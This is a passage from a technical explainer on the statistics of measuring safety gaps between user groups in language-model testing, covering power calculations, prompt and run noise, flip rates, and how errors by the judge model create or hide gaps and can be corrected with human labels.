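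When all clusters have $m$ prompts and the correlation between scores within a cluster is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose a tester reaches the required 1,060 prompts by writing 106 requests in ten wordings each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the set gives only as much precision as about 190 independent prompts. In a paired comparison, the same correction applies to the differences between the groups. These differences are often less correlated within a cluster than the scores are, because difficulty shared by all ten wordings affects both groups and cancels out. They are still correlated if, say, the model treats B worse only on medical topics.

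When a design combines clusters, pairs and several personas, a power formula may no longer fit, and simulation is easier. In the general method Card and colleagues describe, researchers specify the scores they assume and how the results are correlated, generate thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, and run the planned test on each. The power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant gap in the right direction. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, estimates its power this way so that the estimate applies to the test it actually runs.

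### Why small studies exaggerate

A study planned for a gap of three points has a standard error of 3/2.80, or 1.07 points, so its estimate is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.07 = 2.1 points in either direction. If the true gap is only one point, every significant result in the right direction is more than double the true gap, and an accurate estimate would not be significant. About 15 percent of such studies find a significant difference, and their estimates average 2.7 points. About one in 80 of these significant results has the wrong group ahead.

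The estimates average out to one point, so they are fine as a set. The exaggeration comes from picking out the significant ones, as authors, journals and news reports tend to do. In an example from Card and colleagues, two models are compared on 500 questions, the true difference is two points, and the models disagree on 10 percent of the questions. The power is about 25 percent, and a significant result overstates the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is close to 80 percent and the factor falls to 1.1.

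The invented study with 300 separate prompts per group is one of the worse cases. When it detects the true three-point gap, it reports 5.2 points on average. If the next team takes that figure at face value and puts it into the formula, they will plan for about 400 prompts per group, which gives them 41 percent power to detect the real gap. More likely than not, they will fail to replicate a gap that exists.

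Card and colleagues found in 2020 that comparisons without adequate power were common in language processing. On MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases with 1,725 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for the comparison to have adequate power. The claimed improvements averaged 0.6 points. Across the improvements they collected, they estimated that only 46 percent of the comparisons had adequate power. These figures are dated and concern rival models, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of users.

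Calculating power after the study from the observed gap only restates the p-value. Adding prompts until the gap becomes significant doesn't help either, because this will produce a significant gap if continued long enough, even when no real gap exists. The number of prompts, or a proper stopping rule, therefore has to be fixed beforehand.

### Prompt noise and run noise

Everything so far has assumed one run per prompt. Averaging several runs of each prompt is another way to reduce noise, and sometimes a cheaper one.

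Picture each prompt as having its own true gap: the probability of a safe response for A minus the probability for B. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of that true gap from prompt to prompt, which is the prompt noise in a paired comparison. Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the average variance between runs of the same prompt for each group. With $K$ runs per prompt and group, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

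$$n = \frac{7.85\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}{d^2}$$

More prompts reduce both kinds of noise, while more runs reduce only the second. So if new prompts cost nothing, a tester who can afford 2,000 responses per group should always choose 2,000 prompts over 1,000 prompts run twice. Repetition pays when good prompts are scarce or expensive, or when the claim concerns only the prompts in the test. (Retraining the model with another random seed would add a further source of variation, which neither more prompts nor more runs can reduce.)

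For a claim about only these prompts (benchmark accuracy, as opposed to generalized accuracy), $\omega^2$ drops out. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. NIST calls it under-confident for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty, which makes the interval too wide.

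A score alone doesn't show how much of the noise comes from differences between questions and how much from variation between repeated runs. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions on which the tested models averaged roughly 83 percent. On the first set, word problems about small tables, models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, about whether arguments are logically valid, questions differed less and repeated answers to the same question varied more, so extra runs would help more. Keller and colleagues separate the two sources of noise with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of every question. The model can also give narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

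Treating repeated runs as new prompts gives the wrong interval, whether the claim is about new prompts or only about the prompts tested. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times per prompt wording. An analyst who treated the 495 results for one model and wording as separate problems would get an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99. The interval for new problems is too narrow because this is another case of clustering, in which each problem's five runs form a cluster with a correlation between runs of about 0.74.

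#### How much repetition helps

Zhou and colleagues seem to disagree with Wang on this question. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repeated runs would narrow the interval around a model's score by only 14 percent for the median model, and by 23 percent at most. On four problems in five, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs for averaging to remove.

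Wang found that averaging over runs can make a large difference. The example is HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, for two models that each solve about half:

| Comparison of two models | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
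| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, while doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing cancels the shared difficulty of the problems, which is most of the prompt noise, but doesn't affect the run noise. Most of the remaining noise is therefore run noise, which averaging reduces.

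This also explains most of the apparent conflict. Zhou and colleagues measured single scores, which still include all the differences in difficulty. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0.3. Wang found that run noise was larger than prompt noise mostly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a coding test, prompt noise was larger at 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

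A safety gap from a persona test is a paired difference, so Wang's result is the closer guide. It may even understate the benefit of pairing, because Wang expects bigger reductions in noise when the two things compared are similar, and one model with two personas is about as similar as a pair can be. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error due to prompts was about a sixth of the one due to repeated runs. But Wang's data included no safety tests, and Wang says the findings may not extend beyond tests of correctness. The last column of the table gives the observed difference needed for significance, and the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large for the test to have 80 percent power.

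An illustration with costs may help. Suppose the variance of the paired difference is 0.10, of which run noise contributes 0.07 and prompt noise 0.03. For a three-point gap, a tester who runs each prompt once per group needs 870 prompts. With five runs each, 380 prompts are enough, and no number of runs brings the requirement below 260. However, 380 prompts with five runs mean about 3,800 responses, against 1,740 for 870 prompts with one. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs, which in this setting reads

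$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\omega^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of one more prompt}}{\text{cost of one more run}}}$$

where a run includes getting and judging one response for each group. If a prompt that somebody has to write, translate and check costs ten times as much as a run, the best number here is about five. If a program generates prompts for next to nothing, it is one.

Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows the danger of repeating runs without such a calculation. One experiment compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls when estimating models' accuracy on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls on new questions first and then on new wordings. In a second experiment, on 141 safety items, repeats contributed less than 0.5 percent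 of the variance of the average score. However, Messing repeated only the judges' calls and kept the tested models' responses fixed. The result therefore doesn't measure how much the responses would vary, and it isn't an argument against repeated runs in safety tests.

Estimating prompt noise and run noise separately takes at least two runs per prompt, in a pilot if not in the full study. The variance of the per-prompt averages still includes some run noise, so the tester has to subtract $(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K$ to estimate prompt noise. Skipping this step is a common mistake. When Wang skipped it on a set of mathematics problems with five runs each, the estimate of prompt noise was off by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 questions. *AgentFairBench* usefully reports the part of the variation due to demographic group next to the part due to resampling the model, and reports zero if the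 group part comes out negative.

### What a flip rate measures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much safety test results vary between repeated runs. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each prompt ran under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words). A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

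Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 settings, with an average of 24.9 percent. Some of these changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. With two labels, safe and unsafe, the average fell to 17.8 percent when partial compliance counted as unsafe and to 11.4 percent when it counted as safe. The changes also clustered by subject. Llama's answers were by far the least stable on requests for copyrighted text and hardly varied on the 15 prompts about self-harm.

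With a flip rate of 25 percent, the safety score will be off by less than 25 points, for two reasons. First, a prompt counts as flipped if even one of its 20 responses got a different label, so many "unstable" prompts give the same result nearly every time. Second, in any one run, some unstable prompts come out safer than usual and others less safe, and these differences mostly cancel in the average.

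In the worst case, 25 percent of 876 prompts, or 219, are each independently as likely to get a safe response as an unsafe one, and results on the rest don't vary. The number of safe responses then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{219 \times 0.25}$, or 7.4, which is 0.84 points of the safety score. If each of the 219 prompts instead gets a safe response 90 percent of the time, the standard deviation is 0.51 points.

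Run noise still matters for a small gap. With one run per group, the gap includes the noise of both scores, so in the worst case run noise alone gives it a standard error of 1.2 points. A study that aims to detect a three-point gap needs a total standard error of at most 1.07. Run noise also affects the paired formula, because unstable prompts make two groups differ even when the model treats them identically. In the coin-flip case, the groups would differ on 12.5 percent of prompts, and detecting a three-point gap with single runs would take about 1,090 prompts. In the 90 percent case, they would differ on 4.5 percent, and it would take about 390.

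The cancelling also depends on prompts flipping independently. Changing the temperature can push many prompts the same way, and Larsen's 20 settings include four temperatures. A study of a gap should use one fixed temperature for both groups.

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt because a single response from Llama matched the majority label for its prompt only 92.5 percent of the time. That is sound advice for learning how the model handles a particular prompt. But in an average over hundreds of prompts, most of those mismatches cancel out too, so the cost formula is a better guide to the number of runs.

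#### Temperature zero

In Larsen's test, 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed label over five seeds even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word and every run should be identical. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains how this can happen. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. A tiny rounding difference can then change one word, and with it the rest of the response. In that study, only 12 to 58 percent of responses were identical in repeated runs, and 1.0 to 4.3 percent of verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out, but the measured gap in harm still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 between repeats, which is large compared with a gap of 0.03.

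Part of Larsen's 5 to 12 percent comes from the judge. For Qwen 2.5, all five responses were exactly the same on 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. Those 9 are among the model's 81 flips at temperature zero, and the judge may have caused others. For Llama, this happened on 1 of 643 prompts.

Miller advises against using temperature zero to reduce run noise unless testers want to study temperature zero itself. The setting removes most of the run noise, but it can increase prompt noise, and repeated runs remove only run noise. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. At temperature zero, each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure, and the variance between questions triples.

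Testing at temperature zero can also change the gap itself. Suppose a model responds safely to each prompt 95 percent of the time for group A and 92 percent of the time for group B. If temperature zero always produced the more likely outcome, both groups would score 100 percent and the test would show no gap, but users at the normal temperature would still experience the 3-point difference.

Average safety scores also don't show how likely a user is to get a harmful response by repeating a request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. The number of requests that produced at least one harmful response was 6 to 60 times as high as when each request was sampled once, and the models' safety ranking could change. Two populations with equal average scores could differ in the same way if the model's rare failures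 were spread over many requests for one group and concentrated in a few for the other. Measuring that difference takes thousands of runs per prompt, even if estimating the average takes far fewer.

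## How errors by the judge model create or hide a gap

More prompts and runs reduce the chance variation in a safety gap, but they don't correct errors from a judge model that mislabels responses. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly safe responses that it marks safe, and its specificity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it marks unsafe. A perfect judge would score 1.00 on both.

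### The error model

The responses that a judge marks safe include the safe ones it got right and the unsafe ones it let through. If $p$ is the true safety score as a fraction, the observed score $q$ is

$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and 1,900 of 2,000 responses are safe. It passes 1,805 of the safe responses and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones. The observed score is 1,825 out of 2,000, or 91.25 percent, although the true score is 95 percent.

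If the judge has the same error rates for both groups, subtracting one group's score from the other's gives

$$q_A - q_B = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)(p_A - p_B)$$

With this judge the factor is 0.75, so a true gap of three points appears as 2.25. If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, they can shrink a gap but can't create one, because equal true scores stay equal. By the sample-size formula for separate prompts, a study would need about 2,760 prompts per group to detect the shrunken gap, compared with 1,060 if the judge were perfect. The formula for the shrinkage has the same form as the one for mislabelled users, and if the two kinds of error are independent, their factors multiply. With this judge and 85 percent of each sample in the right group, a true gap of three points would appear as 1.6.

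Unequal error rates can do more damage:

| What the judge does | Sensitivity and specificity | True scores, A and B | Observed scores, A and B | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errs equally for both groups | 0.95 and 0.80 | 95 and 92 | 91.25 and 89.0 | 2.25 |
| Fails more of B's safe responses | A: 0.98 and 0.90; B: 0.95 and 0.80 | 95 and 95 | 93.6 and 91.25 | 2.35 |
| Passes more of B's unsafe responses | A: 1.00 and 0.90; B: 1.00 and 0.56 | 95 and 92 | 95.5 and 95.5 | 0.0 |

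In the second row, the model is equally safe for both groups, but the judge's errors create a gap of 2.35 points. The gap comes from the difference in sensitivity. When 95 percent of responses are safe, a one-point difference in sensitivity between the groups moves the gap by 0.95 points, while a one-point difference in specificity moves it by only 0.05. The judge's specificity is ten points lower for B, which narrows the false gap by half a point. A judge that is slightly too strict with one group is therefore the greatest concern when a model's safety scores are high.

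Specificity matters more when many responses are unsafe or when it differs greatly between the groups. In the last row, the judge misses so many of B's unsafe responses that a real three-point gap disappears.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of whether its errors create or hide a gap. In the second row, the judge labels almost 96 percent of all responses correctly. Errors can create a gap even when the judge is equally accurate in both groups. Suppose 95 percent of each group's responses are safe and the judge mislabels 4 percent of responses in each group. If all its errors for A are unsafe responses labeled safe, and all its errors for B are safe responses labeled unsafe, the measured safety rates are 99 percent for A and 91 percent for B.

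The difference in *signed* error between populations biases the comparison, where a wrongly passed response counts as plus one and a wrongly failed response as minus one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about language model evaluation and traces it to epidemiology, where Bross published on the problem in 1954. A diagnostic test that misses more cases in one group of patients than in another similarly distorts the difference in disease rates.

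### Errors that depend on language

Judges can make more mistakes in languages with little training data. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write articles about false claims, using the same 440 requests in eight languages. Native speakers labelled each response as compliance or refusal. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as the judge, agreed with them on 89.9 percent of responses. Agreement was above 85 percent in most languages but notably lower and less stable in Igbo, a Nigerian language. The task was easy by the standards of safety testing, since two people agreed on 97 of 100 responses in an initial sample. Labels that require an opinion about harm are probably less reliable.

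Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge made models look safer or less safe in Igbo. In another of the study's tests, Khan and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier that flags unsafe prompts, on requests for false articles about 195 countries. It flagged 42.6 percent of them in English but only 9.1 percent in Igbo.

Llama Guard classified prompts here, but suppose a judge of responses had the same specificities, 0.426 in English and 0.091 in Igbo, and passed every safe response. If 95 percent of responses were truly safe in both languages, Igbo would appear 1.7 points safer than English. If only 70 percent were safe, Igbo would appear ten points safer. A judge that misses harm in one language can therefore hide the weakness a multilingual test is meant to find.

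### The ten-language exercise

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from a joint test by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Some languages got only part of the set, and the results come from a single run. A third model judged the responses, and then human annotators labelled them, often only one per language.

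The judge and the annotators disagreed in more than 5 percent of cases in six languages: Japanese (18.9 percent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The tests date from February 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for newer judges.

The disagreement rates also shouldn't go directly into the error model, because they seem to combine two questions, whether a response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge agreed with the annotators on acceptability in 97 percent of cases, so disagreement on that question alone would be about 3 percent, not 8.3 percent. A disagreement rate also limits how far the judge could have moved a score, but it doesn't show in which direction.

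The Japanese team published enough detail to work out both. For 400 of the prompts, it compared the judge's labels with the annotators':

| | Human annotators | Judge model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable responses, Model 1 | 79.75% | 89.75% |
| Acceptable responses, Model 2 | 92.50% | 97.25% |
| Gap in acceptable responses | 12.75 points | 7.50 points |
| Refusals, Model 1 | 38.00% | 16.75% |
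| Refusals, Model 2 | 56.00% | 37.50% |
| Gap in refusals | 18.00 points | 20.75 points |

The judge passed every response that the annotators found acceptable, so its sensitivity was 1.00. But it caught only 41 of Model 1's 81 unacceptable responses and 11 of Model 2's 30, which cut the measured gap between the models by two fifths. On the same responses, it missed 56 percent of Model 1's refusals but only 33 percent of Model 2's, which widened the measured gap in refusals. The same arithmetic would apply to gaps between two groups of users.

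The perfect sensitivity may be an overestimate. The Japanese annotators could see which model had written each response and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their labels towards the judge's. In Korea, the judge's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider. If the judge often influenced the human labels, its real error rates are higher than its rate of disagreement with those labels.

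#### Why the judge disagreed with people

The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often passed these responses because of the warning. In Telugu, for example, it passed step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertising campaign because a short discussion of ethics followed them. If a model adds such warnings more often for one group, the judge's specificity will be lower for that group, even if the judge understands both languages equally well.

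The wording of refusals also varies between languages. Farsi refusals tended to begin with an explanation, but the judge recognized a refusal only when it came at the start. In Kiswahili, the judge counted significantly more refusals than the annotators did. If a study measured safety by refusals, these errors would make Farsi look worse and Kiswahili look better, and the measured difference between them would be off by the sum of the two errors.

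Other mistakes came from matching words too literally. One Malay test asked whether the response mentioned "backpropagation", a method for training neural networks. The response described related ideas without using the word, and the judge didn't flag it.

A judge's errors on responses to Telugu prompts may not be errors in reading Telugu. One of the tested models answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, so a tester who checks the judge on Telugu text could get an error rate that applies to few of that model's responses.

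#### The finding that other languages lag slightly

Vij and colleagues concluded that safeguards are slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with every language within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The judge's errors don't undermine this finding, because the reported rates use the human labels wherever the two disagree. If the institutes had relied on the judge, Model 1's Japanese score on the 400 prompts would have been ten points higher. An error that large in one language could have hidden most of the gap.

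Human labels also contain errors, which can differ by language. In one case, the English annotator found a description of how to disable copyright enforcement too vague to be useful, but the French annotator considered a similar description actionable. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content, so up to a fifth came from the annotators.

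The Korean jailbreaking results show how much of a gap can come from real differences in the responses and how much from the evaluators. In 98 cases, the attack worked only in Korean because the responses really differed, and in 29 cases it worked only in English. McNemar's test gives 69²/127, or 37.5. The cases aren't fully independent because both models got the same prompts, but 37.5 is far above the threshold of 3.84. In another 19 cases, only the Korean attack counted as successful because the evaluators had judged the responses differently. If both models received all 251 jailbreak prompts, the real differences produced a gap of 13.7 points and the evaluators added 3.8. Evaluator differences of this size could easily create a three-point gap, though they couldn't explain the 13.7 points here.

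#### The privacy result

English did worse in one category, privacy. On the 148 privacy prompts, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Vij and colleagues call this surprising.

The 8-point gap could be chance. With scores around 85 percent, an unpaired comparison of 148 prompts in each language has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 / 148}$, or 4.2 points, and a 95 percent margin of about 8 points. The languages shared the same prompts, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise. If the results differed on 12 percent of prompts, the margin would be 5.4 points. The 14-point gap exceeds 11.4 points, the largest possible unpaired margin for 148 prompts. However, both gaps compare English with the *best* of several other languages, and selecting the largest of many gaps exaggerates it.

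French has a similar advantage of 6 to 8 points on the 36 prompts about private information, but that is only two or three responses.

Strict labelling may also have lowered the English scores. When a prompt in English asked for a named schoolgirl's exam results, one model asked for more details about her, and the annotator marked this unacceptable because the model should have refused outright. That standard is defensible, but if annotators in other languages were more lenient, English would score lower for the same behaviour. If bilingual annotators labelled responses in both languages, it would help to separate the two explanations.

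### Errors that depend on writing style and group labels

A judge model can treat two groups differently even when they write in the same language. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation affect bias measurements that rely on judge models. This noise distorted the measured bias. The distortion grew with the amount of noise and was smaller for more robust judges. The noise never added, removed or reordered content words, so it is unlikely to have revealed a real bias that the judge had missed.

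Whether this affects a safety gap depends on what the judge receives. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens found that misspellings in users' prompts did not carry over into the language model's responses. But many judging set-ups include the user's request, because a response such as "Yes, that will work" makes no sense without it. The judge then reads group B's spelling along with the response. A tester can avoid this by giving the judge a standard version of the request for both groups, provided the two versions ask for the same thing.

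Explicit group labels don't always affect a judge's scores. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added details about the author to texts before judges evaluated them. Gender labels had a negligible effect with no consistent direction, and judges generally did not use ethnicity as a stable cue. Superficial cues affected judgments of creative writing more than judgments of factual explanations. This suggests that a judge with precise criteria will be less affected by such cues than one asked whether a response "seems safe". The study didn't test safety labels, though, so the evidence is indirect.

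Missing labels can also bias a gap in either direction, as with the race labels that Pipal and colleagues studied. Some judges decline to rate harmful text or return an answer that the software can't read. If a judge skips the most harmful responses and group B receives more of them, dropping the skipped cases makes B look safer. Testers should report each group's share of missing verdicts and have people label those responses.

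### A judge that doesn't know who the user is

Kempermann and colleagues used a judge model, OpenAI's o3, to score health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored the advice twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of the person asking, with otherwise almost the same instructions. Scores for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the judge was given their profiles.

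For users with low vulnerability, adding the profile left the score at 5 or raised it towards 6. For those with medium vulnerability, it lowered the score for health advice from 5 to 4 and barely changed the score for financial advice. So the judge's scores for the least and the most vulnerable users differed by two to three points when it had their profiles, and hardly at all when it didn't. In the error model, the judge without profiles had a lower specificity for vulnerable people, because it passed advice that was unsafe for them in particular.

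Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could solve the problem by describing themselves. They added as many as five facts about the user to the prompt, such as income and debts, so that the model could adapt its advice. For highly vulnerable users, the score from the judge that saw user profiles rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score from the judge that did not see them. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to share, and the two lists were nearly identical.

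The main weakness is that nobody compared o3's scores with those of human experts. A profile that lists debts, illness and isolation might lead a judge to lower its score for any response, even good ones. Because o3 scored all three models on both topics, such an overreaction would have produced the same pattern in all six combinations. The pattern's appearance in all six, which somewhat reassures Kempermann and colleagues, therefore doesn't rule out this error. Researchers could check for it by collecting advice that experts consider safe even for the most vulnerable users and seeing whether adding a profile still lowers o3's score.

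Whether to tell the judge about the user therefore depends on the test. Instructions for building a bomb are unsafe whoever asks for them, so the judge doesn't need the persona, and hiding it removes a possible source of bias. The judge may need the persona for medical and financial advice and some legal questions, where safety can depend on the user. For example, the Cantonese annotators in the ten-language exercise worked from Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test copyright violations was harmless there.

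Some responses may have no single true label. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) notes that researchers usually validate a judge against an average or majority label, and that a judge that matches this label can still disagree with every group of annotators. If older readers rate a response 2 for harmfulness and younger readers rate it 4, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the average but not the rating of either group. In such cases, sensitivity and specificity have meaning only after the tester decides whose opinion counts as the truth.

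### Why a lenient judge matters less for a gap

The choice of judge can have a large effect on a safety score. Messing used three judges to analyse 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the overall average. Another 16.7 percent came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4 percent from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. These three sources together accounted for 73 percent of the variance, and their share stayed between 68 and 83 percent whichever judge Messing left out.

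It would be a mistake to conclude that judges cause 73 percent of the uncertainty in a safety gap. Suppose judge $j$ adds $\lambda_j$ points to everybody's score because it is lenient, and another $\delta_{jA}$ or $\delta_{jB}$ points that depend on the group. The gap it reports is

$$(p_A + \lambda_j + \delta_{jA}) - (p_B + \lambda_j + \delta_{jB}) = (p_A - p_B) + (\delta_{jA} - \delta_{jB})$$

The general leniency $\lambda_j$ cancels. The leniency that differs by group stays in the gap at full size.

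Under the error model the cancellation is only approximate, because a judge with more errors also shrinks the gap. Here are an invented strict judge, with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.95, and a lenient one, with 0.99 and 0.60:

| | Group A (truly 95% safe) | Group B (truly 92% safe) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict judge | 88.6% | 86.0% | 2.6 points |
| Lenient judge | 96.1% | 94.3% | 1.8 points |

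Switching judges changes the scores by seven or eight points but the gap by less than one. A single judge that was lenient with A and strict with B would produce a gap of ten points, while the opposite bias would make B appear almost six points safer. The same problem arises when a tester uses a different judge for each language, perhaps the best available for each, because the judges' general leniency then no longer cancels out when the scores are compared.

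Messing's study didn't compare groups of users, so it can't show how large the group-specific part is. Its demonstrations were only in English, and its analysis left out interactions between the tested model and the judge.

Messing recommends averaging over several judges. This is good advice for a single score, but it helps with a gap only to the extent that the judges have different biases about the groups. If three judges all miss harmful content in Igbo, averaging their scores won't correct the error. Running a second judge on the stored responses is still an easy check, as long as the tester compares the gaps that the two judges produce. If one judge's scores show a three-point gap and the other's show none, at least one judge is treating the groups differently or making so many errors that the gap has almost vanished. If the two gaps agree, the judges may still share a bias.

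### Evidence that judges often treat groups alike

The best evidence against the idea that judges' error rates differ by group comes from Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. They compared labels from a model, gpt-oss-120b, with those of people from different demographic groups on three datasets, which covered irony, sarcasm and hate speech. The model's error rates were fairly similar across groups, ranging from 25 to 39 percent for irony, from 23 to 39 percent for sarcasm and from 15 to 23 percent for hate speech. None of 21 tests for a difference was significant after correction for multiple testing.

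The study's main experiments, on politeness and offensiveness, had the opposite result. Given a few examples to learn from, GPT-5.2 misjudged how offensive people found a set of comments by 8 points for annotators aged 18 to 34 and by 24.5 points for those aged 50 or over. For politeness, the errors were 2.5 and 16.3 points. But the older group supplied only about 46 of the 1,000 politeness ratings and 108 of the offensiveness ratings, judging by how often random sampling picked its members.

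The flat error rates are evidence against large differences between groups, but not against small ones. If a dataset's 1,000 annotations were split into two groups of 500, with an error rate of around 30 percent, a difference would have to be about 11 points to have an 80 percent chance of being significant after the correction. A judge whose sensitivity differed by five points between two groups would probably pass such a test, yet it would create a gap of almost five points between groups that both had a true safety rate of 95 percent. Equal error rates could also hide errors in opposite directions, because the rate counts both kinds of error together.

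Mehrotra and colleagues grouped the people who labelled the texts, so their results show whose opinions the model's judgments match. A measured safety gap between user populations depends on whether the judge makes different mistakes about the responses each population receives. A judge could agree equally well with old and young annotators and still misjudge the responses that older users receive.

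Testers therefore need to check the judge separately for each group they compare. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that covers whether researchers validated the judge in every language they used it for and gave statistical confidence estimates for each. For a small gap, those estimates should cover sensitivity and specificity separately. If human reviewers label 200 of a group's responses safe and the judge passes 190 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 95 percent, with a margin of error of about three points, which is as large as the gap.

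## Correcting for the judge with human labels

If people label a few hundred of the responses that a judge model has already scored, a tester can estimate how often the judge errs and correct its scores. The correction removes the judge's bias but adds noise, because the tester estimates the error rates from a small sample. When the gap between two user populations is only three points, that noise can distort the comparison more than the bias did.

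### Inverting the error model

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge has passed 91.25 percent of group B's responses. The steps are:

1. People label a sample of B's responses without relying on the judge. This is the calibration set. Say they label 400 and find 380 safe and 20 unsafe.
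2. The tester compares their labels with the judge's. The judge passed 361 of the 380 safe responses, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.95. It failed 16 of the 20 unsafe ones, so its estimated specificity is 0.80.
3. The tester solves the judge error model for the true score $p$, given the observed score $q$:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1} = \frac{0.9125 + 0.80 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = 0.95$$

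4. The tester computes an interval that includes the uncertainty from the prompts and from the labels.

The last step uses this variance, in which $n$ is the number of responses the judge scored, $m_s$ and $m_u$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the calibration set, and $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus one:

$$\operatorname{Var}(p) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_s} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_u}\right]$$

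The first term comes from the prompts and the other two from the labels. If each group has its own prompts and labels, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances.

Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the counts used to calculate each error rate. This matters when the judge makes no mistakes in the calibration set. In the Japanese part of the ten-language exercise, for example, the judge passed every acceptable response, so the plain formula would put its sensitivity at exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

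In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, the corrected 95 percent intervals contained the true score about 95 percent of the time. Intervals from the raw judge scores almost never did, except at a few values of the true score where the judge's errors canceled out. The method also worked on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. But the corrected intervals there were 18 to 27 points wide on average, far too wide to show a small gap.

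### Separate labels for each population

Labelling one calibration set and using it for both groups would halve the cost. Unfortunately, it also defeats the purpose. If both groups use the same error rates, the correction only runs the earlier shrinkage formula in reverse:

$$p_A - p_B = \frac{q_A - q_B}{J}$$

A shared correction can therefore only widen the observed gap. It can't remove a gap caused by the judge's errors, or reveal one that those errors masked completely.

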